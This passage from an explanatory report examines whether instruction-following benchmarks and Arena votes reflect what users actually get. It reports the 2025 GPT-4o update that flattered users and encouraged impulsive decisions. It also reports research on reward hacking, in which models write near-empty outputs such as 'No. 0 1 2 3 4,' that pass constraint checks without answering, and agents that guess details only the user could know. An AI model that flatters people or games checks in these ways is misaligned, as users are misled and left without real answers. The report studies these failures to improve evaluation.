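The last figure probably understates how much constraints matter. The researchers asked GPT-4o to give stylistic reasons, which would steer it away from citing compliance, and some votes for conciseness or relevance may come from people who had asked for a short or narrow answer. Many prompts also contain no constraints, and when both responses meet every constraint, compliance can't decide the vote even if the voter cares about it.

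People find the inferred reasons at least plausible. When 50 paid raters saw some of the same pairs and chose among several explanations, they picked GPT-4o's more than 70% of the time. But the raters were also guessing why someone else had voted that way, and nobody asked the original voters.

Accuracy was a reason for fewer than a third of the votes, and people can only reward accuracy they can judge. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference, which would be unnecessary if votes already captured accuracy.

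### Rating each quality separately

One alternative is to ask people about each quality separately. *HELM Instruct*, by Zhang, Mai and colleagues, had evaluators rate single responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. The evaluators were two groups of paid workers and two models, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They rated four models' responses to prompts from seven collections, and each group of workers gave each response two ratings.

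These ratings are absolute. Raters judge a response against a description of what each score means, whereas voters compare it with whichever rival response appeared. A model could win most of its votes and still give incomplete answers if its rivals' answers were worse, and separate ratings would show this. GPT-4 did best overall in the study, but Claude v1.3 had the highest averages for understandability and harmlessness. All four models scored close to the maximum for understandability and had more room to improve on helpfulness and conciseness.

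Evaluators often disagreed about individual responses. Across all criteria, the correlations between pairs of evaluators ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, and agreement was lowest on conciseness and understandability. Agreement with GPT-4 was higher on averages for whole prompt collections than on single responses. Its correlation with one group of workers rose from 0.66 to 0.85, and its correlation with the other group rose from 0.56 to 0.90.

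None of the five criteria covers whether the response met the user's constraints, so the ratings can't show how much constraint satisfaction matters to people. The raters also hadn't written the prompts and didn't need the answers. Rating each criterion separately doesn't necessarily improve judgments, either. *Style Over Substance* tried separate ratings as a remedy for the bias it had found, and they made language models' evaluations considerably more accurate but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations.

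### Can developers inflate their Arena ratings?

Votes are also less informative if developers can choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million Arena comparisons and 243 models, and found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

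The best of several scores for a model is inflated even when the versions submitted are identical, because every rating contains some luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two copies of the same model, Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models in between. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits this noise by publishing only the highest score. The disagreement is about how much a developer can gain this way. The best of 27 equally good versions will, on average, score about two standard errors above its true rating. With margins as wide as those in the Aya test, about ±21 points, the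 gain is roughly 20 points, and it shrinks as votes accumulate. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes come in.

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are hard to reconcile. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while another gives about 50 points from testing twenty. LMArena objected that such results depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions' ratings would vary. LMArena's lower estimate seems more realistic for versions of equal quality.

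New votes can correct a rating that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the version was built to please Arena's voters. In a statement about Meta's Llama 4 entry, quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised for human preference. Until LMArena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard separately, a buyer who relied on the Llama 4 rating was relying on a score for a different model.

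Developers can also learn from the prompts that Arena users send. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. To measure the effect of this data, they trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much Arena data they used. The share of comparisons won against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

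LMArena replied that Arena-Hard relies on a judge model and 500 fixed prompts, so the experiment can't show how much human votes would change. The objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that a developer can tune a model to Arena-style prompts without making it more knowledgeable.

LMArena and the researchers were also closer than they seemed on open models' share of the data. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 38.6%. LMArena's own figure was 40.9%, but it accused the researchers of putting the share at 8.8%.

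According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several private versions, and Arena shares those results only with them. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models it first tested anonymously as preliminary until they receive enough votes after release. This removes most of the luck from the scores, though readers still can't see how many versions a developer tried.

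### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly because users had given the new version positive feedback. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling back the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025) explains how this happened. The company had begun to train the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Together with other changes, this weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery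 and released the update based on the favourable numbers.

Satisfaction ratings and live comparisons are two of the most direct measures of user experience that a company has, and both were misleading in this case. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A person can sincerely give a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan, but they do so before the plan fails. An instruction-following benchmark would probably also have missed the problem, since a flattering response can meet every constraint.

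### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with much better instruction-following scores than its predecessors. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps to instructions and context over several turns of conversation, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 69.6%, compared with 60.4% for the earlier reasoning model o3 and 40.3% for GPT-4o. Many ChatGPT users still complained, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again.

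Many of the complaints had little to do with whether GPT-5 followed instructions. People found its replies short and cold, and they objected that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT as soon as GPT-5 arrived. Some had grown attached to the old model or built their routines around it. A test of whether a model satisfies constraints doesn't measure its warmth or how losing a familiar tool affects people. About a week later, OpenAI responded to the complaints about tone with an update meant to make GPT-5 warmer.

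Other users said that GPT-5 made basic mistakes or ignored their instructions. This seems to contradict the scores, but these users may not have been using the version that got those scores. The 69.6% was for the slower reasoning version, and ChatGPT automatically chose between that version and a faster one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that this mechanism had been broken for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

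Complaints on social media show that a sizeable group of people wanted the old model back, even though the new one scored 29 points higher on an instruction-following benchmark. They can't show how common each problem was, or whether the average user was worse off.

### What people achieve with a model

Three experiments measured task success directly, by giving people a model to work with and checking the results.

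In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) studied 1,298 members of the public in the UK. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors, then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a course of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they normally would. They also gave the scenarios to the models directly.

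| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important symptoms, and others failed to pick the right suggestion from the several the model offered. Scores on standard tests of medical knowledge did not predict these failures.

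*ChatBench*, by Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), applies the same idea to 396 test questions from MMLU. It compares answers from people alone, from two models alone (GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B), and from people who could chat with one of the models. The data includes 7,336 conversations. A model's accuracy alone poorly predicted the accuracy of people using it, and the two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The questions were identical in all conditions, so the difference must come from how people phrased the question, what they left out, and whether they accepted the answer.

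In *The RealHumanEval* by Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), 243 programmers worked on coding tasks either without AI help or with one of seven models, which provided automatic code suggestions or a chat window. Models with higher scores on coding benchmarks generally made programmers more productive, but large gaps in scores did not bring proportionately large gains. Programmers' preferences, measured partly by how often they accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat, did not correlate with their performance.

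The programming study raises the most doubt about votes, because it compared preference and success on the same work and found no relationship. But it covered only one kind of task, and its models are now old. People may also judge a finished email more reliably than a code suggestion, whose faults often appear only when the program runs.

None of the three experiments used an instruction-following benchmark, so they provide no direct evidence about IFEval or IFBench. But if a test of medical knowledge can't predict whether people get good medical help from a model, a test of word counts is unlikely to. Meeting constraints may matter more when the model writes something the user can send as is, like the tenant's email.

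### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a second language model to simulate the user. When Bean and colleagues tried this with their medical scenarios, the simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants did.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested the practice on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an online shop. The user might want to return an item or change an order, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the shop's database in exactly the right state and tells the user everything required. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. The researchers first ran every task five times with GPT-4o also simulating the user, then picked 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five.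 People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then attempted four tasks each, following the same written instructions.

| Tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with people in the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderate | 60% | 39.0% |
| Average of all six levels | 50% | 45.2% |

The averages are close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The typical gap at a given level of difficulty was 15.1 percentage points. Chance accounts for some of the gap on the hardest tasks, which the researchers chose because the agent had failed all five attempts. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. But chance can't explain the whole gap, because it also varied with who was using the agent. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English, who had a success rate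 of 50.6%, and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, who had a success rate of 39.4%.

Simulated users used polite expressions such as "please" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with each group. The agent alone was to blame for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. People more often misunderstood the task or did only part of it. A developer who relied on simulations would therefore spend too little effort helping the agent handle confused or incomplete requests.

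*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reached similar conclusions in a larger comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. The models tested as raters also often gave more favourable ratings than people did.

Both studies kept the agent fixed, so they can't show whether simulated users would rank agents correctly. They might do so even if they get the success rates wrong. But using different simulated users for different agents can affect the comparison. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's success rate as an agent was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the simulated user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

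Developers of new benchmarks still use simulated users. For *EA-Bench*, Xu, Wan and Zhao (2026) had GPT-5.5 play users who leave out facts or contradict themselves, and acknowledged that such results depend on how well the simulation represents people. In 22.7% of the successful outcomes on the easier tasks with imperfect instructions, the agent had not obtained all the information it needed to justify its answer. Some agents had guessed details that only the user could know. A correct guess passes the benchmark, but a real customer could not rely on the agent to guess correctly again.

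### Satisfaction and retention in real products

No published study appears to relate instruction-following scores to satisfaction ratings or continued use in a deployed product. Companies that run chatbots have the necessary data, since they can see which model answered, how the user rated the answer and whether the user came back. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes such data but gives no figures and doesn't compare the data with a benchmark.

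The nearest public source is Agent Arena, a leaderboard that Arena launched in June 2026 for agents carrying out people's own tasks. Besides preference, it uses signals from the work itself, including whether the user finally marks a task as a success and whether their messages contain more praise than complaints. A third signal, steerability, is the closest of the three to instruction following because it measures whether users get what they asked for when they correct the agent.

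Even these signals depend heavily on their definitions. Until September 2026, the steerability score covered only what a model did after a correction, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena now scores every turn it can judge. The success signal records what the user believed when they clicked, so approving a spreadsheet with a hidden error counts as a success.

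## Can a response pass every check without answering the request?

A response can pass every check in IFEval or IFBench without answering the request, because both benchmarks test only whether it meets the constraints. If the tenant's email to the landlord said only "3 March!", it would pass both checks that a program can run, because it mentions the date and is under 100 words. Some of the best current models occasionally write responses that are almost as empty.

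### A program that always writes "AAA"

Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, ran IFEval on a program that ignores the prompt and always outputs the same text, such as "AAA". (Yi Zhou is not the Zhou who created IFEval.) The program scored 17.55 out of 100. GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI didn't train to follow instructions, scores 19.72.

The list of constraints that Zhou and colleagues published with IFEval makes it possible to work out where the points come from.

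| Constraint | Does "AAA" meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Use no commas | Yes |
| Leave out certain words | Yes |
| Write at most a given number of words or sentences | Yes |
| Use a certain letter or word fewer than a given number of times | Usually |
| Write at least a given number of words or sentences | No, unless the minimum is one |
| Include a keyword, a title, bullet points or a closing phrase | No |
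| Use only lowercase letters, or wrap the response in JSON or quotation marks | No |

A program that outputs only "AAA" does well on constraints that forbid or limit something, because such a short response easily avoids things like commas. If a prompt asks for a slogan of at most ten words with no commas, "AAA" meets both limits and gets full marks even at the prompt level.

This shows that the bottom of IFEval's scale is nearer 18 than zero. It doesn't explain scores around 90, which require meeting many constraints that "AAA" fails. But a capable model can score higher than "AAA" does by reading the constraints and writing whatever satisfies them, with little regard for the rest of the prompt.

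### Current models on IFBench

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in leading models. They ran the models on IFBench and scored constraint satisfaction as usual, with a program and prompt-level loose grading. Three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

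Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. To test whether those models were simply worse at the requests, the researchers also gave models the same requests without the constraints, and all the models in this comparison got high ratings. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, most of all for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

In the clearest case, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request with a full explanation that the judges rated 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model's entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges gave this response 2.00, but it passed IFBench's check.

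The model could have answered the request and still met the constraint, because an explanation can easily contain five numbers, such as dates or quantities. Yoon and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to training that rewards models for passing the checks.

### How far to trust the quality ratings

The ratings come from language models, which tend to prefer long responses. The judges' instructions also list depth and creativity among the qualities to reward. A response that obeys a tight word limit will usually have less depth than one with no limit, so ratings will probably drop somewhat even when a model handles the constraint well.

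What the judges could see also matters. The researchers describe the rating as a measure of how well the response answers the request. A judge that saw the request but not the constraint would mark down an odd format even though the user had asked for it. These problems make the average drop hard to interpret, but any reader would still reject "No. 0 1 2 3 4" as an explanation.

A more serious difficulty is that some constraints are odd enough to conflict with the task. Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, give the example of a tiramisu recipe that must not use any word twice. A good recipe has to repeat words like "add" and "the", so no response can be both good and compliant. One model might write a useful recipe and fail the check, while another writes a string of unique words and passes. Across many such prompts, the second model would have higher constraint satisfaction and lower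 response quality, even if the two were equally skilled. Some of the negative relationship between these two measures across models could therefore reflect whether each model prioritizes the constraint or the task when it can't satisfy both.

The annotators who checked IFBench's prompts could rule out constraints that made no sense for the request, such as a constraint about code on a request for a summary, but a constraint that suits the topic can still spoil the answer.

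Many odd constraints still allow a good answer, however. One IFBench prompt asks for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Yoon and colleagues print two responses that both pass the program's check. The first lists the four words, each after a "!?!?", without defining any of them, while the second gives a short definition of each. A judge model rated the first 1 out of 10 and the second 6.

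### Why two separate scores are not enough

Users usually want a response that meets every constraint and also answers the request adequately. Publishing a quality score next to the constraint score helps, but two separate rates only set upper and lower limits on how often responses do both.

Let *a* be the share of prompts on which a model meets every constraint, *b* the share on which it answers the request adequately, and *j* the share on which it does both. Every prompt counted in *j* is also counted in *a* and *b*, so *j* can't be larger than either.

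For the lower limit, count the failures. The model breaks a constraint on a share 1 − *a* of the prompts and answers inadequately on a share 1 − *b*. If these failures never fall on the same prompt, the model fails in one way or the other on (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) of the prompts, and this is the worst case. Subtracting that from 1 leaves *a* + *b* − 1. A share can't be negative, so

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ *j* ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

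Suppose model A meets every constraint on 90 of 100 prompts and answers 70 adequately. If the 10 prompts where it breaks a constraint are all among the 30 it answers poorly, it does both on 70 prompts. If the two groups don't overlap, it fails on 40 prompts and does both on 60. Model B meets every constraint on 80 prompts and answers 85 adequately.

| Model | Constraints met | Adequate answers | Lowest joint success | Highest joint success |
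| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 85% | 65% | 80% |

The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these figures which model is better. B could be ahead by 20 points, or A could be ahead by five. A leaderboard based only on constraint satisfaction would put A first by ten points. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, joint success would be *a* × *b*, or 63% for A and 68% for B, but they may be related. Joint success would be near its lower limit if a model drops the answer to meet a constraint, and near its upper limit if hard prompts cause both kinds of failure at once.

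A buyer knows even less when only the constraint score is public. Grok 4.3 scored 83.3% on IFBench, so at most 83.3% of its responses to those prompts both met the constraints and answered the request. In principle, the share could be anything below that.

### Measuring both on the same response

*IFEval-Audio* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a response gets both the format and the content right. Each of its 280 test items has a recording, an instruction such as "list the items using Roman numerals", and a reference answer. The researchers used strict rules to check the format and a judge model to check whether the content matched the reference. They counted a response as an overall success only if it passed both checks.

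The results are reported separately for six kinds of instruction. Adding these up gives each model's totals, and the first two columns of scores give the limits on joint success.

| Model | Format followed | Content correct | Possible joint success | Actual joint success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (audio version) | 67.9% | 65.0% | 32.9–65.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.5% | 60.4% | 27.9–60.4% | 48.6% |
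| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4% | 64.6% | 30.0–64.6% | 49.6% |
| Whisper transcription plus a text model | 58.9% | 54.6% | 13.6–54.6% | 41.1% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 53.2% | 53.2% | 6.4–53.2% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 30.4% | 52.5% | 0–30.4% | 18.9% |

GPT-4o followed the format on 190 items and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 189, so a benchmark that ignored correctness would score them almost equally. But GPT-4o led by 18 items on joint success. Even so, the six models rank nearly the same by format as by joint success. Only the two Gemini models, which are close on both measures, swap places.

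All six models got both the format and the content right more often than they would have if the two kinds of failure were unrelated. For GPT-4o, that would have happened about 44% of the time with unrelated failures. The results showed no sign of a general conflict between following the format and getting the content right. Using capital letters or numbered lists rarely makes a question harder to answer, and a model that mishears a recording can get both the format and the content wrong. The judge model may also have marked some correct content as wrong because the format looked odd.

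The overlap between the two kinds of failure varied a great deal, even for one model, and would be hard to guess from the separate rates. On instructions about length, every response from Gemini 2.0 Flash that had the right length also had the right content, so joint success was 38%, the highest the separate rates allowed. On instructions about format, such as JSON, the model made 3 formatting errors and 18 content errors in 50 items. No response had both kinds of error, so joint success was 58%, the lowest the separate rates allowed.

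### Questions with a known answer

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tests both answering correctly and following instructions, without a judge model. It takes multiple-choice questions from five existing tests of knowledge and reasoning and adds an instruction that changes how the model must present the answer, such as printing it in capitals, spelling it backwards, writing a number in words, or adding one to it. If the correct option is "Paris" and the instruction is to reverse the text, the only correct output is "siraP". A program can check this by exact comparison, and "nodnoL" fails because it follows the instruction but gives the wrong city.

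GPT-4o answered 81% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When instructions were added, its accuracy fell by 18 to 37 points, depending on the category. Llama 3.1 405B started slightly higher, at 83%, but lost 39 to 45 points. Someone who looked only at the original scores would have picked Llama, which did worse once the instructions were added.

Some of this loss comes from the difficulty of the instructions. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, so spelling a word backwards is harder for them than it looks. The researchers therefore also used instructions that should not change the answer, such as "add one if the answer is a number" when the answer is a word, and accuracy still fell. For the largest models, it dropped 10–15% on most of these instructions and about 35% on those that involved reversing text or changing its case.

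Murthy and colleagues also sorted the errors automatically by comparing each wrong output with a list of likely mistakes. An output that matched a wrong option counted as a knowledge error, and a correct option in the wrong form counted as an instruction error. The largest models made relatively few knowledge errors but many instruction errors, so they often failed the task even though they knew the answer. Current models probably do much better, but a benchmark that tests only knowledge would still miss this kind of failure.

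### Reasoning models that forget the format

A model can also improve at a task while getting worse at following the format. In Moon, Hong and colleagues' *Metric Calculating Benchmark* (2025), a model must calculate how similar two texts are by following a written procedure, without running code. The instructions average more than 5,000 characters and cover 33 similarity measures. The final result must be within 5% of the correct value and, as a separate test, must appear after the label "[Final]".

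The researchers compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Two of the reasoning models were ordinary models trained further on responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The last column shows the limits on joint success, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Correct result | Required label | Possible joint success |
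| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.8% | 97.4% | 23.3–25.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on R1 responses | 37.3% | 85.7% | 23.0–37.3% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 48.0% | 54.0% | 2.1–48.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.1% | 94.9% | 20.9–26.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on R1 responses | 39.6% | 79.2% | 18.8–39.6% |
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 92.4% | 33.3–41.0% |

The reasoning models were more accurate but left out the label more often. QwQ-32B got almost twice as many results right as Qwen2.5-32B but used the label only about half the time, so its rate of joint success (a correct result with the label) could be far higher or far lower than Qwen2.5-32B's. GPT-4o's rate was certainly higher than Qwen2.5-32B's, because its lowest possible joint success is above Qwen2.5-32B's highest. The separate rates for accuracy and label use are sometimes enough to compare models on joint success, especially when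 a model nearly always gets one of the two parts right.

Which model is more useful depends on whether a person or a program reads the response. A person would accept a correct number without its label, but a program that searches for "[Final]" would find nothing in almost half of QwQ-32B's responses.

The effect of reasoning depends on the constraint. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tests Qwen3 models of five sizes on IFEval with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the pass rate consistently fell for repeating the prompt word for word. It stayed about the same or improved for word counts, which benefit from planning.

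### Does adding a constraint make the answer less accurate?

Yoon and colleagues relied on ratings to measure the drop in quality. Several 2026 studies avoided that problem by using questions with right and wrong answers. They found that constraints can lower accuracy, but how much depends heavily on the model and the constraint.

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoided impossible constraints by taking them from a model's own responses. They collected the problems that the model had solved without any constraints. From each successful response they extracted five properties, such as its length, a word it used and the method it followed, and added these to the problem as constraints. In principle, the model could solve the problem and meet all five constraints by writing the same response again.

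The models often failed to solve the problems, though Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 21 tested, solved an average of 91.4% across mathematics, coding and questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.9% on IFEval but solved only 50.8% of the coding problems. In a separate test with up to 16 required keywords, eight models met more than 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the mathematics problems they had solved before.

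These figures overstate the harm that constraints do, because a model will fail some problems it once solved whenever the wording changes, even if the new wording contains no constraints. Qi and colleagues measured this effect in six models by rewording mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained versions. The models still solved between 92.6% and 97.9% of the reworded problems, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% of those with constraints. The difference ranged from 2.9 to 8.0 points across the models, which is a better estimate of the effect of the constraints themselves.

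Some of the remaining loss comes from grading. The researchers read 50 failed responses and found faulty reasoning in some, but others had the right solution and lost credit for a missing unit or an unexpected format. A person would have accepted many of these correct solutions.

IFEval scores are a fair guide to the average share of problems a model still solves, with a rank correlation of 0.64 across the 21 models. There are large exceptions, such as GLM-Z1-32B, which scored 90.5% on IFEval but still solved only 64.9% of the problems.

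In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX instead of ordinary text. Across 144 comparisons on mathematics, science and logic problems with six open-weight models, requiring a format significantly lowered accuracy in 72 and significantly raised it in four. But three of the four commercial models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt simply asked for the format, and two of them gained 2.5 points.

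Lee and colleagues also tested writing. A judge model might give good text a lower score because of its LaTeX markup, so they had the judge rate the text before and after removing the markup. Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points with the markup and 7.8 without it, so the writing itself had got worse.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that an output format lowers a model's accuracy when the problem is already near the limit of what the model can solve. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% in free text but only 52.5% in JSON. On easy problems, JSON made little difference to any of the four models. Even a very strong model can lose accuracy if the problems are hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven fewer of 133 competition problems in JSON than in free text.

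Lee and colleagues found no such drop for Haiku 4.5, which scored slightly higher in JSON than in free text. The results probably differ because the two studies required different output. Fan's JSON format had fields for the known values, the approach, every step and a check of each step, and Haiku often ran out of space before it finished. In the same study, GPT-4o mini lost nine points with a lighter JSON format and 26 with the heavy one. Fan also cites a 2026 analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 cases.

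Both studies found that models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they solved the problem in free text first and then converted the answer to the required format. The models could evidently both solve the problem and follow the format, but not always at the same time.

Added requirements can make newer and larger models less accurate too. *SciMIF* (2026) tests models on scientific questions with and without such requirements. GPT-5.2 and the largest Qwen3.5 model were more accurate without them in most fields.

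A benchmark that doesn't check whether answers are correct can't detect any of these losses. If a model meets a constraint but gives a wrong answer as a result, its score goes up.

### The case for checking only the constraints

The simplest defence of IFEval is that Zhou and colleagues meant it to test only instruction following, which they call "one core capability" of language models, and never presented it as a test of usefulness. They also wanted developers to see which kinds of constraint a model tends to break.

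Measuring one ability at a time makes failures easier to understand. When a model fails IFEval's comma check, the developer knows exactly what went wrong. When a model fails a question in *KCIF*, it may not have known the answer, or it may have known it and mishandled the instruction. Murthy and colleagues built lists of likely mistakes to tell these apart, but could classify only about 80% of the errors.

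Checks by a program also take little compute, and they give the same response the same result every time. Judge models are less consistent. Zhou and Shbita found that on ComplexBench, which relies partly on a judge model, scores for identical responses varied by up to 2% between runs, which is as large as many of the gaps between leading models.

Human annotators also disagree with each other. For *IF-RewardBench* (2026), they judged whether responses had followed a wide range of constraints, including many that a program can't check. Their initial agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They marked about three quarters of the constraints as followed, so this kappa means they disagreed on roughly one in eight. Judging whether an answer is adequate is often harder than judging whether it follows a constraint, so a score that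 requires both will usually be noisier than a score for constraints alone.

These are good reasons to keep benchmarks that ignore correctness, but they don't justify treating the scores as a measure of how well a model serves its users. Yoon and colleagues point out that Artificial Analysis assesses instruction following with IFBench's constraint scores alone. Other benchmarks test correctness, but they don't fill this gap because they use different prompts, usually without constraints. Even if two benchmarks perfectly measured how often a model is correct and how often it meets the constraints on the same prompts, the share of responses that do both could still vary widely.

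How much this matters depends on how the response is used. If a program has to read it, a broken format can make a correct answer useless, so meeting the constraints is valuable in itself. It matters less to the tenant who wants the heating repaired. A 110-word email that gets the repair done is better than a 90-word one that never mentions the heating, though only the shorter email would pass the word-limit check.

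## What happens when models are trained to pass the checks?

Training a model to pass an instruction-following benchmark's checks raises its score quickly but often makes its answers worse. The programs that grade IFEval and IFBench can also grade a model's responses during training, and the model then learns to produce whatever passes, including responses that ignore the request. Developers can limit the damage by also rewarding good answers, but the score then usually rises less. A high score is a weaker predictor of users' experience when the developer has trained the model on the checks.

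### How the training works

Pyatkin and colleagues call the method IF-RLVR, for instruction following by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. IF-RLVR repeats four steps over tens of thousands of prompts:

1. Take a request and attach constraints that a program can check.
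2. Have the model write several responses to the same prompt (16 in Pyatkin's runs).
3. Run the checks on each response and turn the results into a reward.
4. Adjust the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

With *n* constraints, the simplest reward is the share that the response meets:

*R* = (*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *v*<sub>n</sub>) ÷ *n*

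Each *v* is 1 if the response meets that constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model writes four responses to the tenant's request for an email of under 100 words that mentions 3 March:

| Response | Under 100 words | Mentions 3 March | Reward | Reward minus average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A clear 85-word email with the date | Yes | Yes | 1 | +0.375 |
| "3 March!" | Yes | Yes | 1 | +0.375 |
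| A clear 130-word email with the date | No | Yes | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| A clear 110-word email without the date | No | No | 0 | −0.625 |

Training pushes the model towards "3 March!" as strongly as towards the good email, and away from a longer email that would probably get the heating repaired. Training can reinforce a shortcut only after it appears in a response, but that is likely over so many attempts. Very short responses also have an advantage under many constraints, because each extra sentence could break one.

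Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show which part of the user's aim the reward leaves out. If *x* is the request, *c* the constraints and *y* a response, then

P(*y* | *x*, *c*) = P(*c* | *x*, *y*) × P(*y* | *x*) ÷ P(*c* | *x*)

The last term is the same for every response, so the best response has the highest product of the first two. The first, P(*c* | *x*, *y*), is the chance that the response meets the constraints, which the checks measure. The second, P(*y* | *x*), is how likely the response would be if the user had made the request without constraints, which the reward doesn't measure. "3 March!" meets every constraint but would be a very unlikely response to the unconstrained request.

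### Higher scores and worse answers

Pyatkin and colleagues designed IFBench so that models could not have seen its prompts. They collected some of its 58 constraint types from language model users and wrote others to test skills such as counting and copying. They attached these constraints to unreleased WildChat messages.

Models that did well on IFEval did much worse on IFBench, which tests new constraints. Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench. The gap alone doesn't prove that models had overfitted to IFEval, since the researchers also chose the new constraints to be difficult. Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting. Models trained on IFEval's constraint types but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20, consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on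 a range that included the tested numbers.

For the main experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues started with an intermediate version of Tülu 3 8B that had already been trained with DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse responses. They trained it on IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. In a separate run, they also based the reward on a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer.

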